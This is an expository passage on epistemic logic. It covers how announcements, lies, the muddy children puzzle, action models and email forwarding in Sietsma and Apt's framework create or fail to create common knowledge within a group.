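Alma has called the office and knows whether it will be closed, but she doesn't know what Daniel thinks of Clare. In state 1, all three know q and know that Clare wouldn't have sent the note without knowing q. They have common knowledge of m because it is true in every state. But the path 1 ∼_a 2 ∼_d 3 leads to a state where q is false, so Alma doesn't know that Daniel knows q, and q is not common knowledge.

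Apt and colleagues assume that senders send only what they know to be true, and that everyone has common knowledge of this. In their models a state consists of a set of true facts and a set of messages, and every fact in the messages must be among the true ones. This rule would exclude state 3. When someone sends a fact to a group, the proof that the group has common knowledge of it has two parts. First, every member of the group has received the message, so no member's step can lead to a state without it. This gives the group common knowledge that the message was sent. Second, the assumption about senders ensures that the fact is true in every state that contains the message.

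Ordinary conversation relies on similar assumptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. Both already knew this, but he wants her to know that he knows it. This works only if she knows that he wouldn't say so unless he knew he was at fault, and he must know that she will take it that way. If each also knows that the other can draw the same inferences, they gain a further level of knowledge. To gain every level, they need common knowledge of the assumptions.

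### Lying to a group

Now suppose Clare knows the office will be open but writes to Alma and Daniel that it will be closed. Everyone takes it for granted that Clare knows whether it will be open. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, works through a similar case, in which one agent knows the truth and tells two others the opposite. The table lists what each person considers possible.

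| State | Clare | Alma and Daniel before the lie | Alma and Daniel after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open (actual) | open | open, closed | closed |
| Closed | closed | open, closed | closed |

The last column comes from van Ditmarsch's (2011) rule for believed announcements. We keep all the states and the speaker's links, and remove the addressees' links to any state in which the speaker doesn't believe what she says. Clare doesn't believe q in the open state, so Alma and Daniel stop considering that state possible. Their relations are now those of the two-state model above, with "open" as u and "closed" as v.

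Alma and Daniel therefore have common belief in q, although q is false. The three agents together do not, because Clare still considers the open state possible. But Alma and Daniel each believe that all three have common belief in q, since no path leads out of the closed state. Van Ditmarsch makes the same point about a single addressee, who comes to believe that he and the speaker have common belief in what she told him. Alma, Daniel and Clare also commonly believe, correctly, that Clare sent the message.

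In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch and colleagues define common belief with the reflexive closure. Taken literally, this definition means no lie could give a group common belief in what the liar said, because the lie is false in the actual state. Requiring at least one accessibility step, which their language can also express, solves this problem.

The usual way to model a truthful public announcement is to delete the states in which it is false. This cannot model lies, since it would delete the actual state. Deleting states also preserves equivalence relations, so it could never give a false belief to agents who started with knowledge. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) uses believed announcements instead, because a formula has no truth value at a deleted state.

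Removing links can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose Daniel already believed that the office would be open. Clare's lie removes his only link, so he considers no state possible and believes everything, including contradictions. His relation is no longer serial, so the updated model is not a KD45 model. Van Ditmarsch suggests that an addressee can either reject an announcement that contradicts his beliefs, perhaps concluding that the speaker is mistaken, or rank states by plausibility and revise his beliefs consistently. If Daniel rejects the message, he and Alma don't get common belief in q, because he doesn't believe it.

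Van Ditmarsch also suggests a condition for successful lying. The speaker believes φ is false, the addressee considers φ possible, and the two have common belief that the speaker knows whether φ is true and the addressee does not. This shared confidence in the speaker also lets an honest message inform people of its content.

A lie about what people know can even become true because someone believes it. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study such cases in *True Lies*, and van Ditmarsch gives the following example. Anne and Bill have each been told a natural number, and they know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill then lies that he knows hers, although he can't tell whether she has 2 or 4. If Bill had 1, he would know, because Anne would have 0 or 2, and with 0 she would have known his number.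 So Anne believes him, concludes that he has 1, and announces that she now knows his number. If she had 4, she would have recognized the lie, because Bill would have 3 or 5 and couldn't know her number in either case. Bill therefore learns from her mistaken announcement that she has 2, so his claim to know her number is now true.

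## How an announcement makes a fact common knowledge

The previous sections covered whether a group with given information has common knowledge of a fact. An announcement changes that information. The standard example is the muddy children puzzle, in which a father tells his children something they can all see for themselves, and this lets them work out something none of them knew.

### The muddy children

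Anne, Bill and Cath have been playing outside, and some of them have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and each time the three answer simultaneously. They reason perfectly, answer truthfully, and have common knowledge of all this.

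The muddy children puzzle is older than epistemic logic. Van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, finds a version in a 1942 puzzle book, where three Greek philosophers wake from a nap with painted faces. An 1823 footnote to Rabelais describes a possible ancestor, a French party game with blackened cork.

Suppose Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. Everybody says "no" to the first question, since each of them sees some mud and nobody can see their own face. Anne then reasons that if she were clean, Bill would have seen two clean faces and, knowing that somebody was muddy, would have said "yes". He said "no", so she is muddy. Bill reasons the same way about her answer, and both say "yes" to the second question. Cath still says "no", because she can't rule out that all three children are muddy. She learns that she is clean when the others say "yes".

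Now suppose all three are muddy. Anne reasons that if she were clean, Bill and Cath would be the only muddy children, and both would say "yes" to the second question, as Anne and Bill did when only two children were muddy. They say "no", so she concludes that she is muddy. Bill and Cath reason the same way about themselves, and all three say "yes" to the third question. In general, if k children are muddy, they say "no" to the first k − 1 questions and "yes" to the next.

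Let p be the fact that at least one child is muddy. When two or more are muddy, every child knows p before the father speaks, but p is not yet common knowledge. Let 110 stand for the state in which Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean, and label the other seven states the same way. A child cannot tell apart two states that differ only in that child's own digit, so a step between states that some child cannot tell apart changes at most one digit. The only state where p is false is 000, which is k steps from any state with k muddy children. With G as the three children, E_G^{k−1} p is therefore true before the father speaks and E_G^k p is false.

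With two muddy children the path is

110 ∼_a 010 ∼_b 000,

so Anne does not know that Bill knows p. If she were clean, he would see no mud at all. With three the path is

111 ∼_a 011 ∼_b 001 ∼_c 000.

Before the father speaks to three muddy children, everyone knows that everyone knows p, but Anne does not know that Bill knows that Cath knows it. With either two or three muddy children, Anne's argument needs a formula that is false until he speaks. With two, she relies on Bill knowing p even if she is clean. With three, she relies on Bill knowing that Cath would know p even if Anne and Bill were both clean. The father's statement makes these formulas true, along with every other level of "everyone knows". Halpern and Moses point out that E_G^k p would be enough for k muddy children, so the children never use all of the common knowledge he gives them.

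### What has to be true of the announcement

By the induction rule, the father's announcement gives the children common knowledge of p if, whenever he has made it, everyone knows both p and that he has made it. This must hold in every state that the children's uncertainty can lead to. That amounts to four conditions: the statement is true and the children trust it, all of them receive it, they receive it together, and they have common knowledge that the first three conditions hold.

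If the father says p when nobody is muddy, each child sees two clean faces, wrongly concludes "it must be me", and says "yes" to the first question. If p is true but Bill doesn't trust his father, Bill would not know p in state 010, where he sees two clean faces. He would say "no" to the first question in that state as well as in 110, so Anne can't infer from his "no" that she is muddy.

Much the same happens if someone misses the statement. Suppose Bill is listening to music and the others can see that he is. Anne and Cath then have common knowledge of p between them. But if Anne were clean, Bill would still think it possible that nobody was muddy, so again she learns nothing from his "no".

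The statement can also reach each child separately. Halpern and Moses note that if the father took each child aside without the others noticing, telling them would not help. Each would hear something they already knew, and nobody would learn that anyone else had heard it. In a variant that van Ditmarsch describes, the father tells the children that he will give each of them the information privately, in an envelope. They trust him but don't know when the others will get theirs. All the envelopes arrive before his next question. If only Anne is muddy, she realizes at once that she is. If Anne and Bill are muddy, neither ever works out that they are muddy, however often the father asks. Anne cannot rule out that Bill's envelope is still on its way, in which case he would say "no" whether or not she was muddy.

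Everyone can also hear a true and trusted statement at the same moment without having common knowledge that they did. Suppose the children wear earpieces and the father speaks into all three at once, but no child knows whether the others' earpieces are on. Each child then secretly looks at the control panel and sees that they all are. Now every child knows that the others heard the father, but nobody knows that the others know this. If only Anne and Bill are muddy, what they know is enough, since each only needs to know that the other heard. If all three are muddy, Anne needs to know that Bill knows that Cath heard. She doesn't, so all three go on saying "no" forever.

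Trust in the speaker must also be common knowledge. As with Clare's message about the closed office, everyone trusting the speaker is not enough if someone doubts that the others do.

### Copresence, community and Lewis's basis

People who hear an announcement don't check an infinite list of conditions, so they must have some shorter way to see that the conditions hold. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall described two such ways in 1981. One is copresence, in which people are together with the fact, or with the announcement of it, and can see that they are. When the father gathers the children in front of him, each child sees the others listening. The other is membership of a community. Licensed drivers who have never met have common knowledge of what a red light means because everyone in that community has to know it.

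Halpern and Moses compare community membership to information installed in a processor before it joins the network. But they find no obvious way to imitate copresence for processors that can only send each other messages.

Lewis's account of common knowledge explains how a finite amount of evidence can support every level. It requires a state of affairs, the basis, that people can recognise together. Here the basis, A, is that the father has stood in front of the children and said that at least one of them is muddy. Bozdag and Roy use a version of the account by Cubitt and Sugden, with four conditions:

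- If A holds, every child has reason to believe that A holds.
- Any child who has reason to believe A has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe A too.
- Any child who has reason to believe A has reason to believe p.
- The children share standards of reasoning. If A gives one child reason to believe something, that child has reason to believe that A gives the others reason to believe it.

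Since A holds, Anne has reason to believe A, and therefore p. She also has reason to believe that Bill has reason to believe A. Because they share standards of reasoning, she has reason to believe that Bill has reason to believe p. By the same argument, Bill has reason to believe that Cath has reason to believe p. Anne can expect him to reach that conclusion from A, so she has reason to believe that Bill has reason to believe that Cath has reason to believe p. Each repetition of the argument adds one level.

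This generates an infinite list of reasons to believe, but Anne can have a reason to believe something without ever forming the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version that replaces reasons to believe with knowledge, and proves that this version implies common knowledge at every level. When partitions represent what people know, a typical basis is a block of the meet of those partitions.

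The difference between reasons and knowledge matters in a case by Harvey Lederman, which Bozdag and Roy take up. Two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, look at a sailboat with a 300 cm mast. It seems plain to both that the mast is taller than 100 cm, but neither can judge heights exactly. For all Roman knows, the mast looks a little shorter than 300 cm to Columba, and she thinks it may look shorter still to him, and so on. After enough steps the height falls below 100 cm, so the contestants lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though it is in full view.

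Bozdag and Roy reply that the contestants do have common knowledge of the mast's height in Lewis's sense. Roman can have good reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall even if he can't rule out that it is slightly shorter. This fits the intuition that the height is public. But Bozdag and Roy assume that the contestants' shared view of the stage is the right kind of basis for common knowledge, and a defender of the infinite list could question that.

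### Deleting states

Public announcement logic, which Jan Plaza introduced in 1989, can be used to calculate the effect of an announcement. Announcing φ deletes every state in which φ is false and keeps the links between the remaining states. The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ is true after φ is announced. Only a true statement can be announced, so [φ]ψ counts as true wherever φ is false. The idea of deleting states is older than the logic, and *Logics of Communication and Change* (van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi, 2006) traces explicit statements of it to Robert Stalnaker, Irene Heim and others from the 1970s on.

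The rule assumes all four conditions. It deletes states for everyone at once, and leaves no state in which someone missed the announcement or doubted it. If φ is a plain fact about the world, such as p, deleting other states does not change whether φ is true in a given state. So φ is true in every remaining state and is common knowledge.

The table runs the rule on the puzzle. It counts the children's answers as announcements too, as does *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024).

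| Announcement | States left if 110 is actual | States left if 111 is actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | all eight | all eight |
| The father says p | all but 000 | all but 000 |
| Answers to the first question | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| Answers to the second question | 110 | 111 |

The father's statement deletes 000, a state that none of the children considered possible if at least two of them are muddy. The deletion still matters because 000 was Anne's only alternative to 100. In 100 she would now know that she was muddy and would say "yes". When all three say "no" to the first question, they therefore rule out 100, 010 and 001. If 110 is actual, Anne's alternative 010 and Bill's alternative 100 are now gone, so both know that they are muddy. Their "yes" to the second question, together with Cath's "no", leaves only 110. If 111 is actual, each child still has an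 alternative after the first question, so they all say "no" again, which deletes the three states with two muddy children.

If the father had not made his announcement, every child would be uncertain in all eight states and would answer "no" in each. Their answers would therefore delete no states, and the model would stay the same however many questions he asked.

### Announcements that do not become common knowledge

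Suppose somebody says to Anne, who has not looked outside, "It is raining and you do not know it." Let r be the fact that it is raining. The statement is then r ∧ ¬K_a r, and there are two states, rain and dry, which Anne can't tell apart. The statement is true in the rain state and false in the dry one, so we delete the dry state. Anne now knows that it is raining, which makes the statement false. The announcement was true, trusted and fully public, and it is now common knowledge that the announced sentence is no longer true.

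The announcement still gave common knowledge of r, and also common knowledge that r ∧ ¬K_a r was true just before the speaker announced it. The puzzle arises only for statements about what people know, because removing states can change whether these statements are true.

The muddy children do something similar when they all say "no", which announces that none of them knows whether they are muddy. If only Anne and Bill are muddy (110), this becomes false after the first "no", since Anne and Bill then know. If all three are muddy (111), it stays true after the first "no", since all three are still uncertain. But it does not become common knowledge, because Cath cannot rule out 110, where Anne and Bill would know. After the second "no", only 111 remains possible, so everyone knows and the announcement is now false.

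### Relativised common knowledge

To find out what one person will know after an announcement, it is enough to look at the model before it. The principle is

[φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [φ]ψ).

If φ is true, agent i knows ψ after φ is announced exactly when i already knows that ψ would be true after the announcement. Such equivalences let one rewrite any formula about announcements as one without them, provided that the formula doesn't mention common knowledge.

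The corresponding equivalence for common knowledge, [φ]C_G ψ ↔ (φ → C_G [φ]ψ), is not valid. In the email model, suppose somebody announces to all four people that either Alma has forwarded Clare's email or Clare never sent it, and call this φ. It is true in states 2 and 0, so the announcement deletes state 1. No one confuses state 2 with state 0, so in state 2 all four now have common knowledge of m. Before the announcement, state 0 was reachable from state 2 through state 1. In state 0, φ is true and m is false, so [φ]m is false there, and C_G [φ]m is false in state 2. The equivalence fails because its right-hand side can depend on paths through states that the announcement removes.

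Van Benthem and colleagues therefore add an operator that ignores such paths. Relativised common knowledge, C_G(φ, ψ), is true when every path for G that stays within states where φ is true ends in a state where ψ is true. Ordinary common knowledge is the case where φ is something always true. The correct principle is

[φ]C_G ψ ↔ (φ → C_G(φ, [φ]ψ)).

In state 2 of the example, the only path within states 2 and 0 never leaves 2, where [φ]m is true. So C_G(φ, [φ]m) is true there, as it should be.

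The operator C_G(φ, ψ) evaluates ψ in the old model, so it is better read as "after an announcement of φ, G would have common knowledge that ψ was true before it". The simpler reading, "G will have common knowledge of ψ once somebody announces φ", is right only when the announcement doesn't change the truth of ψ. For example, if G consists only of Anne, C_G(r, ¬K_a r) is true in the rain state because she does not yet know that it is raining, but announcing r makes ¬K_a r false. The principle for announcements therefore has [φ]ψ, not just ψ, inside the operator.

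Adding relativised common knowledge simplifies the calculations and also makes the language more expressive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, no formula with only announcements and ordinary common knowledge is equivalent to C_G(r, ¬K_a r). Once the language includes relativised common knowledge, announcements do not let it express anything more.

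### Everyone must learn it at once

So far we have treated an announcement as a single step from one model to another. If we include time in the states, we can track how each person's information changes from moment to moment. Fagin and colleagues show that if a group acquires common knowledge, all its members acquire it at the same moment.

Suppose the children lack common knowledge of p at one moment and have it at the next. A group has common knowledge of a fact exactly when any given member knows that it does. So at the earlier moment no child knows that they have common knowledge of p, and at the later moment every child does. All three children's information must therefore have changed between the two moments, and Anne's cannot have changed before Bill's. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) gives essentially this argument.

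Fagin and colleagues also prove a converse. An event is local to an agent if the agent always knows whether it is happening. Suppose each member of a group has a local event, and whenever one of these events is happening, they all are. Then, whenever the events are happening, the group has common knowledge that they are. To see why, let ψ be the statement that at least one of them is happening. Whenever ψ is true, each member's own event is happening, so each member knows ψ. So ψ → E_G ψ is true in every state, and the induction rule gives ψ → C_G ψ. Their example is a handshake, in which neither person can take part without the other.

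No two children hear a voice at exactly the same instant, so in a model that measures time finely enough, they never have common knowledge of the father's statement p. Fagin and colleagues consider such a model, in which each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process the statement. The children can still solve the puzzle. A child who sees k muddy foreheads can say "no" to the first k questions and "yes" afterwards, and these answers are correct in both the fine model and the simple one. On this view, the simple model is good enough unless we also require the children to answer at exactly the same instant.

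Gonczarowski and Moses prefer to change the definition of common knowledge. Two people who meet at a café table seldom notice each other at the same moment, but it seems wrong to say they lack common knowledge of their meeting. The new definition therefore attaches knowledge to events instead of moments. The children have common knowledge of p in this sense if Anne, when she hears the father, knows that Bill, when he hears him, knows that Anne, when she hears him, knows p, and so on. This requires a guarantee that if one child hears the father then all do, but they need not hear him at the same time, so the definition also covers messages that take time to arrive.

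### Telling only some of the group

Deleting states cannot model an announcement that only some agents hear. Suppose it is raining, none of the children has looked outside, and the father tells only Anne and Bill about the rain. Cath still considers it possible that it is dry, so the dry state must remain in the model. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, by Baltag, Moss and Solecki, develops a logic for such announcements, including ones that outsiders suspect.

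Their method models actions the way epistemic logic models states. An action model lists the possible actions and, for each agent, a relation linking the actions she cannot tell apart. Each action has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the action to take place. Suppose Cath sees the father talking to Anne and Bill but can't hear him. The model then has two actions. In "tell", he tells them that it is raining, and the precondition is r. In "chat", he talks about something else, and there is no precondition. Anne and Bill can tell these actions apart, but Cath cannot.

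The states of the updated model are all pairs of an old state and an action whose precondition is true in that state. An agent can tell two pairs apart exactly when she can tell apart their old states or their actions. Baltag, Moss and Solecki call this model the update product in *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022).

| New state | Anne and Bill cannot rule out | Cath cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
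| rain, tell (actual) | rain-tell | all three |
| rain, chat | rain-chat, dry-chat | all three |
| dry, chat | rain-chat, dry-chat | all three |

The pair of "dry" and "tell" is missing because the precondition of "tell", that it is raining, fails in "dry". The number of states has increased from two to three, which deleting states cannot do. Anne and Bill have common knowledge that it is raining. Cath does not know whether it is raining or whether the other two know.

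If Cath doesn't suspect anything, only her relation changes. When the father tells the others, she considers only "chat" possible, so in the actual state she considers rain-chat and dry-chat possible but not rain-tell. She falsely believes that Anne doesn't know whether it is raining. Her relation is no longer reflexive, so the model now describes beliefs that may be false. A public announcement is the simplest case. It is a single action that nobody confuses with any other, and its update product gives the same result as deleting states. Baltag and colleagues prove that a language with fully private announcements can express things that a language with only public ones cannot.

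A group can also have common knowledge that an announcement was made when only some of its members learn the content. Van Benthem and colleagues take three players, Alice, Bob and Carol, who each hold one of the cards p, q and r. Alice shows her card to Bob while Carol watches without seeing which card it is. The action model has one action for each card, which Alice can perform only if she holds that card, and only Carol cannot tell the three actions apart. All six deals survive the update, but Bob can now tell them all apart. Whatever the deal is, he and Alice have common knowledge of which card she holds. Since this is true in all six states, the three players have common knowledge that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of Alice's card, although Carol does not know which card it is.

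## Forwarded messages and nested common knowledge

In the card game, one event gave three players common knowledge that two of them had common knowledge of Alice's card. Forwarding an email has a similar effect on people who never meet. When Alma forwards Bob an email that Clare sent to her and Daniel, Bob sees both the message and its recipients. Bob and Alma then have common knowledge that Alma, Clare and Daniel have common knowledge of Clare's message. Sietsma and Apt built a framework for deriving such facts after any exchange of emails. Blind copies complicate most of its definitions, so we start without them.

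### Messages inside messages

The framework has a finite set of agents and a set of notes. A note stands for the text that somebody types, and its meaning plays no role. Each agent i starts out with a set of notes L_i, and the other agents don't know which notes are in it. There are two kinds of message:

- s(i, l, G) is the message in which agent i sends note l to the group G.
- f(i, l.m, G) is the message in which agent i forwards message m to the group G and adds note l.

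The group G must have at least one member. Sietsma and Apt assume that everyone holds a blank note, which allows forwards without a comment, and f(i, m, G) stands for a forward that adds only that note. Clare's message is m = s(c, l, {a, d}), and Alma's forward is m′ = f(a, m, {b}).

The message inside a forward can itself be a forward. If Bob forwards m′, which contains m, then both m and m′ are parts of his message. This nesting has no limit, so even four people with a single note have infinitely many messages available.

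### Legal states

A state consists of the finite set of messages that people have sent, together with every agent's initial notes. Not every set of messages could have come about, since Alma can't forward an email that Clare never wrote. Sietsma and Apt call a state legal if its messages can be put in an order that meets three conditions:

1. Anyone who forwards a message has sent or received that message earlier.
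2. Anyone who sends a note in a new message either held the note from the start or has received an earlier message that contains it.
3. The same goes for anyone who adds a note to a forward.

The order may be partial, meaning that it need not specify which of two messages came first. An equivalent test is to start with empty mailboxes and let people send the messages one at a time, each only when the sender has what she needs to send it. The state is legal exactly when all the messages can be sent this way. Sietsma and Apt prove that it doesn't matter which available message is sent next, because sending a message only adds to mailboxes and so never blocks another.

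The set that contains only m′ is not legal, because m is missing. The set with m and m′ is legal if Clare held the note l. Bob can't forward m by itself, since he neither sent nor received it, but he can forward m′ with m inside. He can also type the note l into a new message, but its readers can't tell from it where he got the note.

Checking each message separately is not enough to show that a state is legal. Sietsma (2012), in *Logics of Communication and Knowledge*, gives an example with six messages. Suppose Clare, who holds the notes p, q and r, sends p to Alma, q to Bob and r to Daniel. Alma forwards her message to Bob with r added, Bob forwards his to Daniel with p added, and Daniel forwards his to Alma with q added. Each forwarder could have learned the added note from one of the other messages. But Alma can have r only from Daniel's forward, Daniel can have q only from Bob's, and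 Bob can have p only from Alma's. None of the three forwards could have been sent first, so the state is not legal.

States don't record when agents sent their messages, or in what order. The agents have no clocks and can't count the messages that others exchange. They also can't agree on a code beforehand, such as sending two particular notes to signal a third fact. Sietsma and Apt rule these things out so that agents learn only from the structure of the messages.

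As in the three-state model, agent i cannot tell two legal states apart if it started with the same notes and has sent and received the same messages in both. Communication is synchronous under this definition, because every message in a state has reached all its recipients.

The full model contains every legal state. For instance, after Clare has written, she can't rule out that Alma has sent Bob some other note. The three-state model from the start of the email story keeps only the possibilities that involve m and m′. The two models give the same result for every formula about m computed below.

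### The epistemic content of a message

Someone who reads an email learns its text, and also that the other people on the list have received it, that those people have learned the same thing, and so on. Sietsma and Apt express all this in a formula, which we can call the epistemic content of the message and write EI(m).

For a message with a note, it is common knowledge among the participants that the sender has sent it:

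EI(s(i, l, G)) = C_{{i} ∪ G} s(i, l, G).

For a forward, the new participants have common knowledge of two things, namely that someone has sent the forward and that the epistemic content of the original is true:

EI(f(i, l.m, G)) = C_{{i} ∪ G} (f(i, l.m, G) ∧ EI(m)).

As before, let A = {Alma, Clare, Daniel} and B = {Alma, Bob}. Clare's message has the content EI(m) = C_A m. Alma's forward has the content

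EI(m′) = C_B (m′ ∧ C_A m).

A group has common knowledge of a conjunction exactly when it has common knowledge of each part, so this formula is equivalent to C_B m′ ∧ C_B C_A m. The operator C_A comes from the original message and C_B from the forward, and each further forward adds another operator at the front.

### Why a message is equivalent to its content

Sietsma and Apt prove that m ↔ EI(m) is true in every legal state for every message m, which means that a message is in the state exactly when its participants have all the common knowledge that its epistemic content, EI(m), describes.

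The right-to-left direction needs only the truth principle, that whatever a group has common knowledge of is true. If EI(m) holds, a nonempty group has common knowledge of something that includes m, so m is true.

For the left-to-right direction, we first show that the participants of m have common knowledge of m whenever someone has sent it. On any path that starts from a legal state containing m and follows the participants' relations, each step links two states that some participant can't tell apart. That participant has sent and received the same messages in both, including m, so m is in the next state too. Therefore m is in every state on the path, however long it is. This is the induction rule again, since all participants of m know m whenever it is true.

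The argument also applies to forwards, so the participants of a forward have common knowledge that someone has sent it. The proof that they also have common knowledge of the original's content is by induction on the number of layers. Let f be a forward of m, and assume that m → EI(m) is true in every legal state. By condition 1, every legal state that contains f also contains m, so EI(m) is true there. Every state that the participants of f can reach contains f, so f and EI(m) are both true in all those states, and therefore EI(f) is true. Every forward contains a message with one layer fewer, and the innermost message always contains only a note, so the proof covers every message.

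Since m and C_A m are true in the same states, we can replace one with the other inside any formula, so C_B C_A m is equivalent to C_B m. Once Bob knows that Clare has sent m to Alma and Daniel, he also knows that the three of them have common knowledge of it, because everybody in the framework takes for granted that messages arrive. If the mail server were unreliable, he could know m without knowing this. For the same reason, EI(m′) is equivalent to C_B m′ and to m′ itself, so the longer formula only spells out what follows from the forward.

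To find out whether agent i knows ψ after an exchange, Sietsma and Apt check whether the epistemic contents of all the messages in the state together imply K_i ψ in every legal state. This works for questions about what people have sent, but it misses knowledge of what they have not sent. If Clare has written to Alma and Daniel and nobody has sent anything else, Clare knows that she hasn't forwarded her message to Bob. That doesn't follow from EI(m), because in other legal states she has sent both the message and the forward. To find such knowledge, one has to examine the states directly.

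### Why the original must stay intact

The proof for forwards depends on condition 1, which requires any state with a forward to also contain the original message, with the same note, sender and recipients. If Alma could delete Daniel's name from the header before forwarding the email, Bob's copy would be consistent with a state in which Clare had written to Alma alone. Bob would still know that Clare had sent Alma the note, but not that Daniel had it, so C_B C_A m would be false even though Alma had forwarded Clare's full text. If Alma could also invent the text, Bob would learn nothing about Clare from the forward.

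Real email programs let people edit what they forward, so the framework relies on the assumption that they don't. This assumption is true in every legal state, so it is common knowledge among all the agents.

A forward also keeps an added note together with the message it belongs to. In an example adapted from Sietsma and Apt, Clare emails a draft to herself and then forwards that email to Bob with the note "confidential". Bob can pass on only the whole forward, including the note, so Clare knows that anyone who knows of her original email has also seen the note. If she sends Bob the forward and the note as separate messages, he can pass on one without the other, and Clare no longer knows this. So one can't always replace a forward with a comment by a plain forward and a second email, even though Bob receives the same two items either way.

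### The order of the operators

In the three-state model, state 1 contains only m, and state 2 contains both m and m′. A's blocks are {0} and {1, 2}, and B's blocks are {0, 1} and {2}. We can evaluate a nested formula from the inside out.

| State | m | C_A m | C_B m | C_B C_A m | C_A C_B m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | false | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | true | false | false | false |
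| 2 | true | true | true | true | false |

C_A m is true in states 1 and 2. C_B C_A m is true only in state 2, the only state whose block for B lies entirely within those two. C_B m is also true only in state 2, but the block for A around state 2 contains state 1 as well, so C_A C_B m is false. Alma and Bob therefore have common knowledge that Alma, Clare and Daniel have common knowledge of the message, but Alma, Clare and Daniel don't have common knowledge that Alma and Bob have common knowledge of it, because Clare and Daniel haven't seen the forward.

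In a formula that comes from forwards, the leftmost group joined last. Its members know about the earlier messages because their own message contains them. The participants in an earlier message learn nothing from it about who will receive it later.

### Expanding nested operators into words

C_G φ is true exactly when K_w φ is true for every word w over G. So C_B C_A m is true exactly when K_u K_v m is true for every word u over B = {a, b} and every word v over A = {a, c, d}. The combined word uv has no b after a c or a d. Conversely, we can split any such word right after its last b into a word over B followed by a word over A. C_B C_A m is therefore true exactly when K_w m is true for every word w in which no b comes after a c or a d. For C_A C_B m, the words are instead those in which no c or d comes after a b.

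| Formula | In English | Follows from C_B C_A m | Follows from C_A C_B m | In state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K_c K_d m | Clare knows that Daniel knows m | yes | yes | true |
| K_b K_a m | Bob knows that Alma knows m | yes | yes | true |
| K_b K_c m | Bob knows that Clare knows m | yes | no | true |
| K_a K_b K_c K_d m | Alma knows that Bob knows that Clare knows that Daniel knows m | yes | no | true |
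| K_c K_b m | Clare knows that Bob knows m | no | yes | false |
| K_b K_c K_b m | Bob knows that Clare knows that he knows m | no | no | false |

K_w m is false in state 2 for exactly the words w that C_B C_A m leaves out, so the formula describes all the iterated knowledge of m that the four people have there.

Parikh, in *Levels of Knowledge, Games, and Group Action*, calls the set of words w for which K_w φ is true the level of φ. Dropping letters from a word in the level always gives another word in the level. For example, if Bob knows that Clare knows that Daniel knows m, then Bob knows that Daniel knows m, because Clare can only know what is true. So if cb is missing from the level, every longer word with a c somewhere before a b is missing too. A level can therefore be described by its minimal missing words, which are the missing words for which dropping any letter gives a word in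 the level. In state 2 they are cb and db. Parikh uses Graham Higman's theorem on ordering words by dropping letters to prove that a level has finitely many minimal missing words, in any model and for any fact.

Some levels do not come from nested common knowledge. In one of Parikh's examples, a speaker wants Ann to know about his seminar and wants to know that she knows. If she knew that he knew this, she might feel obliged to come, so he has a student tell her without mentioning him. He then knows that she knows, but she does not know that he knows that she knows. Parikh and Eric Pacuit proved that, if immediate repeats like K_a K_a count as a single K_a, every set of words closed under dropping letters is the level of some fact in some finite model. Forwarding produces only a few of these levels.

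### A second forward

Now suppose Bob forwards Alma's message to Clare and Daniel. His message is m″ = f(b, m′, {c, d}), and its participants are H = {Bob, Clare, Daniel}. (In Sietsma and Apt's story he also blind-copies Alma.) The result is state 3. Since Alma isn't a participant, she can't tell state 3 from state 2. Clare and Daniel can now tell them apart because they received Bob's email.

| Actual state | Messages sent | Alma cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | Clare and Daniel cannot rule out |
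| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | m | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | m, m′ | 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | m, m′, m″ | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The content of Bob's forward has three operators:

EI(m″) = C_H (m″ ∧ C_B (m′ ∧ C_A m)).

In English, this means that Bob, Clare and Daniel have common knowledge that Bob forwarded Alma's message to Clare and Daniel. They also have common knowledge that Alma and Bob have common knowledge both that Alma forwarded Clare's message to Bob and that Alma, Clare and Daniel have common knowledge that Clare sent it.

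Clare gets her own text back, two layers down, and she still learns something. In state 2 she didn't know whether Bob knew about her message. In state 3 she knows that he does, and K_c K_b m is true. So are the fifteen other formulas of the form K_i K_j m, which means that everyone knows that everyone knows m. Of the sixty-four words of length three only acb and adb are missing, because the path

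3 ∼_a 2 ∼_c 1 ∼_b 0

leads to a state without m, and Daniel can take Clare's place on it. Alma doesn't know that Clare knows that Bob knows m, since for all she knows Bob has kept her forward to himself.

Only Alma's relation links state 3 to state 2, only Clare's and Daniel's link 2 to 1, and only Bob's links 1 to 0. A word that leads from state 3 to state 0 must therefore contain an a, later a c or a d, and later still a b. The words without this pattern are exactly those made up of a word over H, then one over B, then one over A, so C_H C_B C_A m again describes the whole level.

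| State | Level of m | Minimal missing words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C_A m | b |
| 2 | C_B C_A m | cb, db |
| 3 | C_H C_B C_A m | acb, adb |

Each forward in this chain supplies the words missing from the previous state but leaves new missing words that are one letter longer. The added letter stands for an agent left out of the latest message. To determine whether a longer chain could remove all the missing words, we need to consider the group as a whole.

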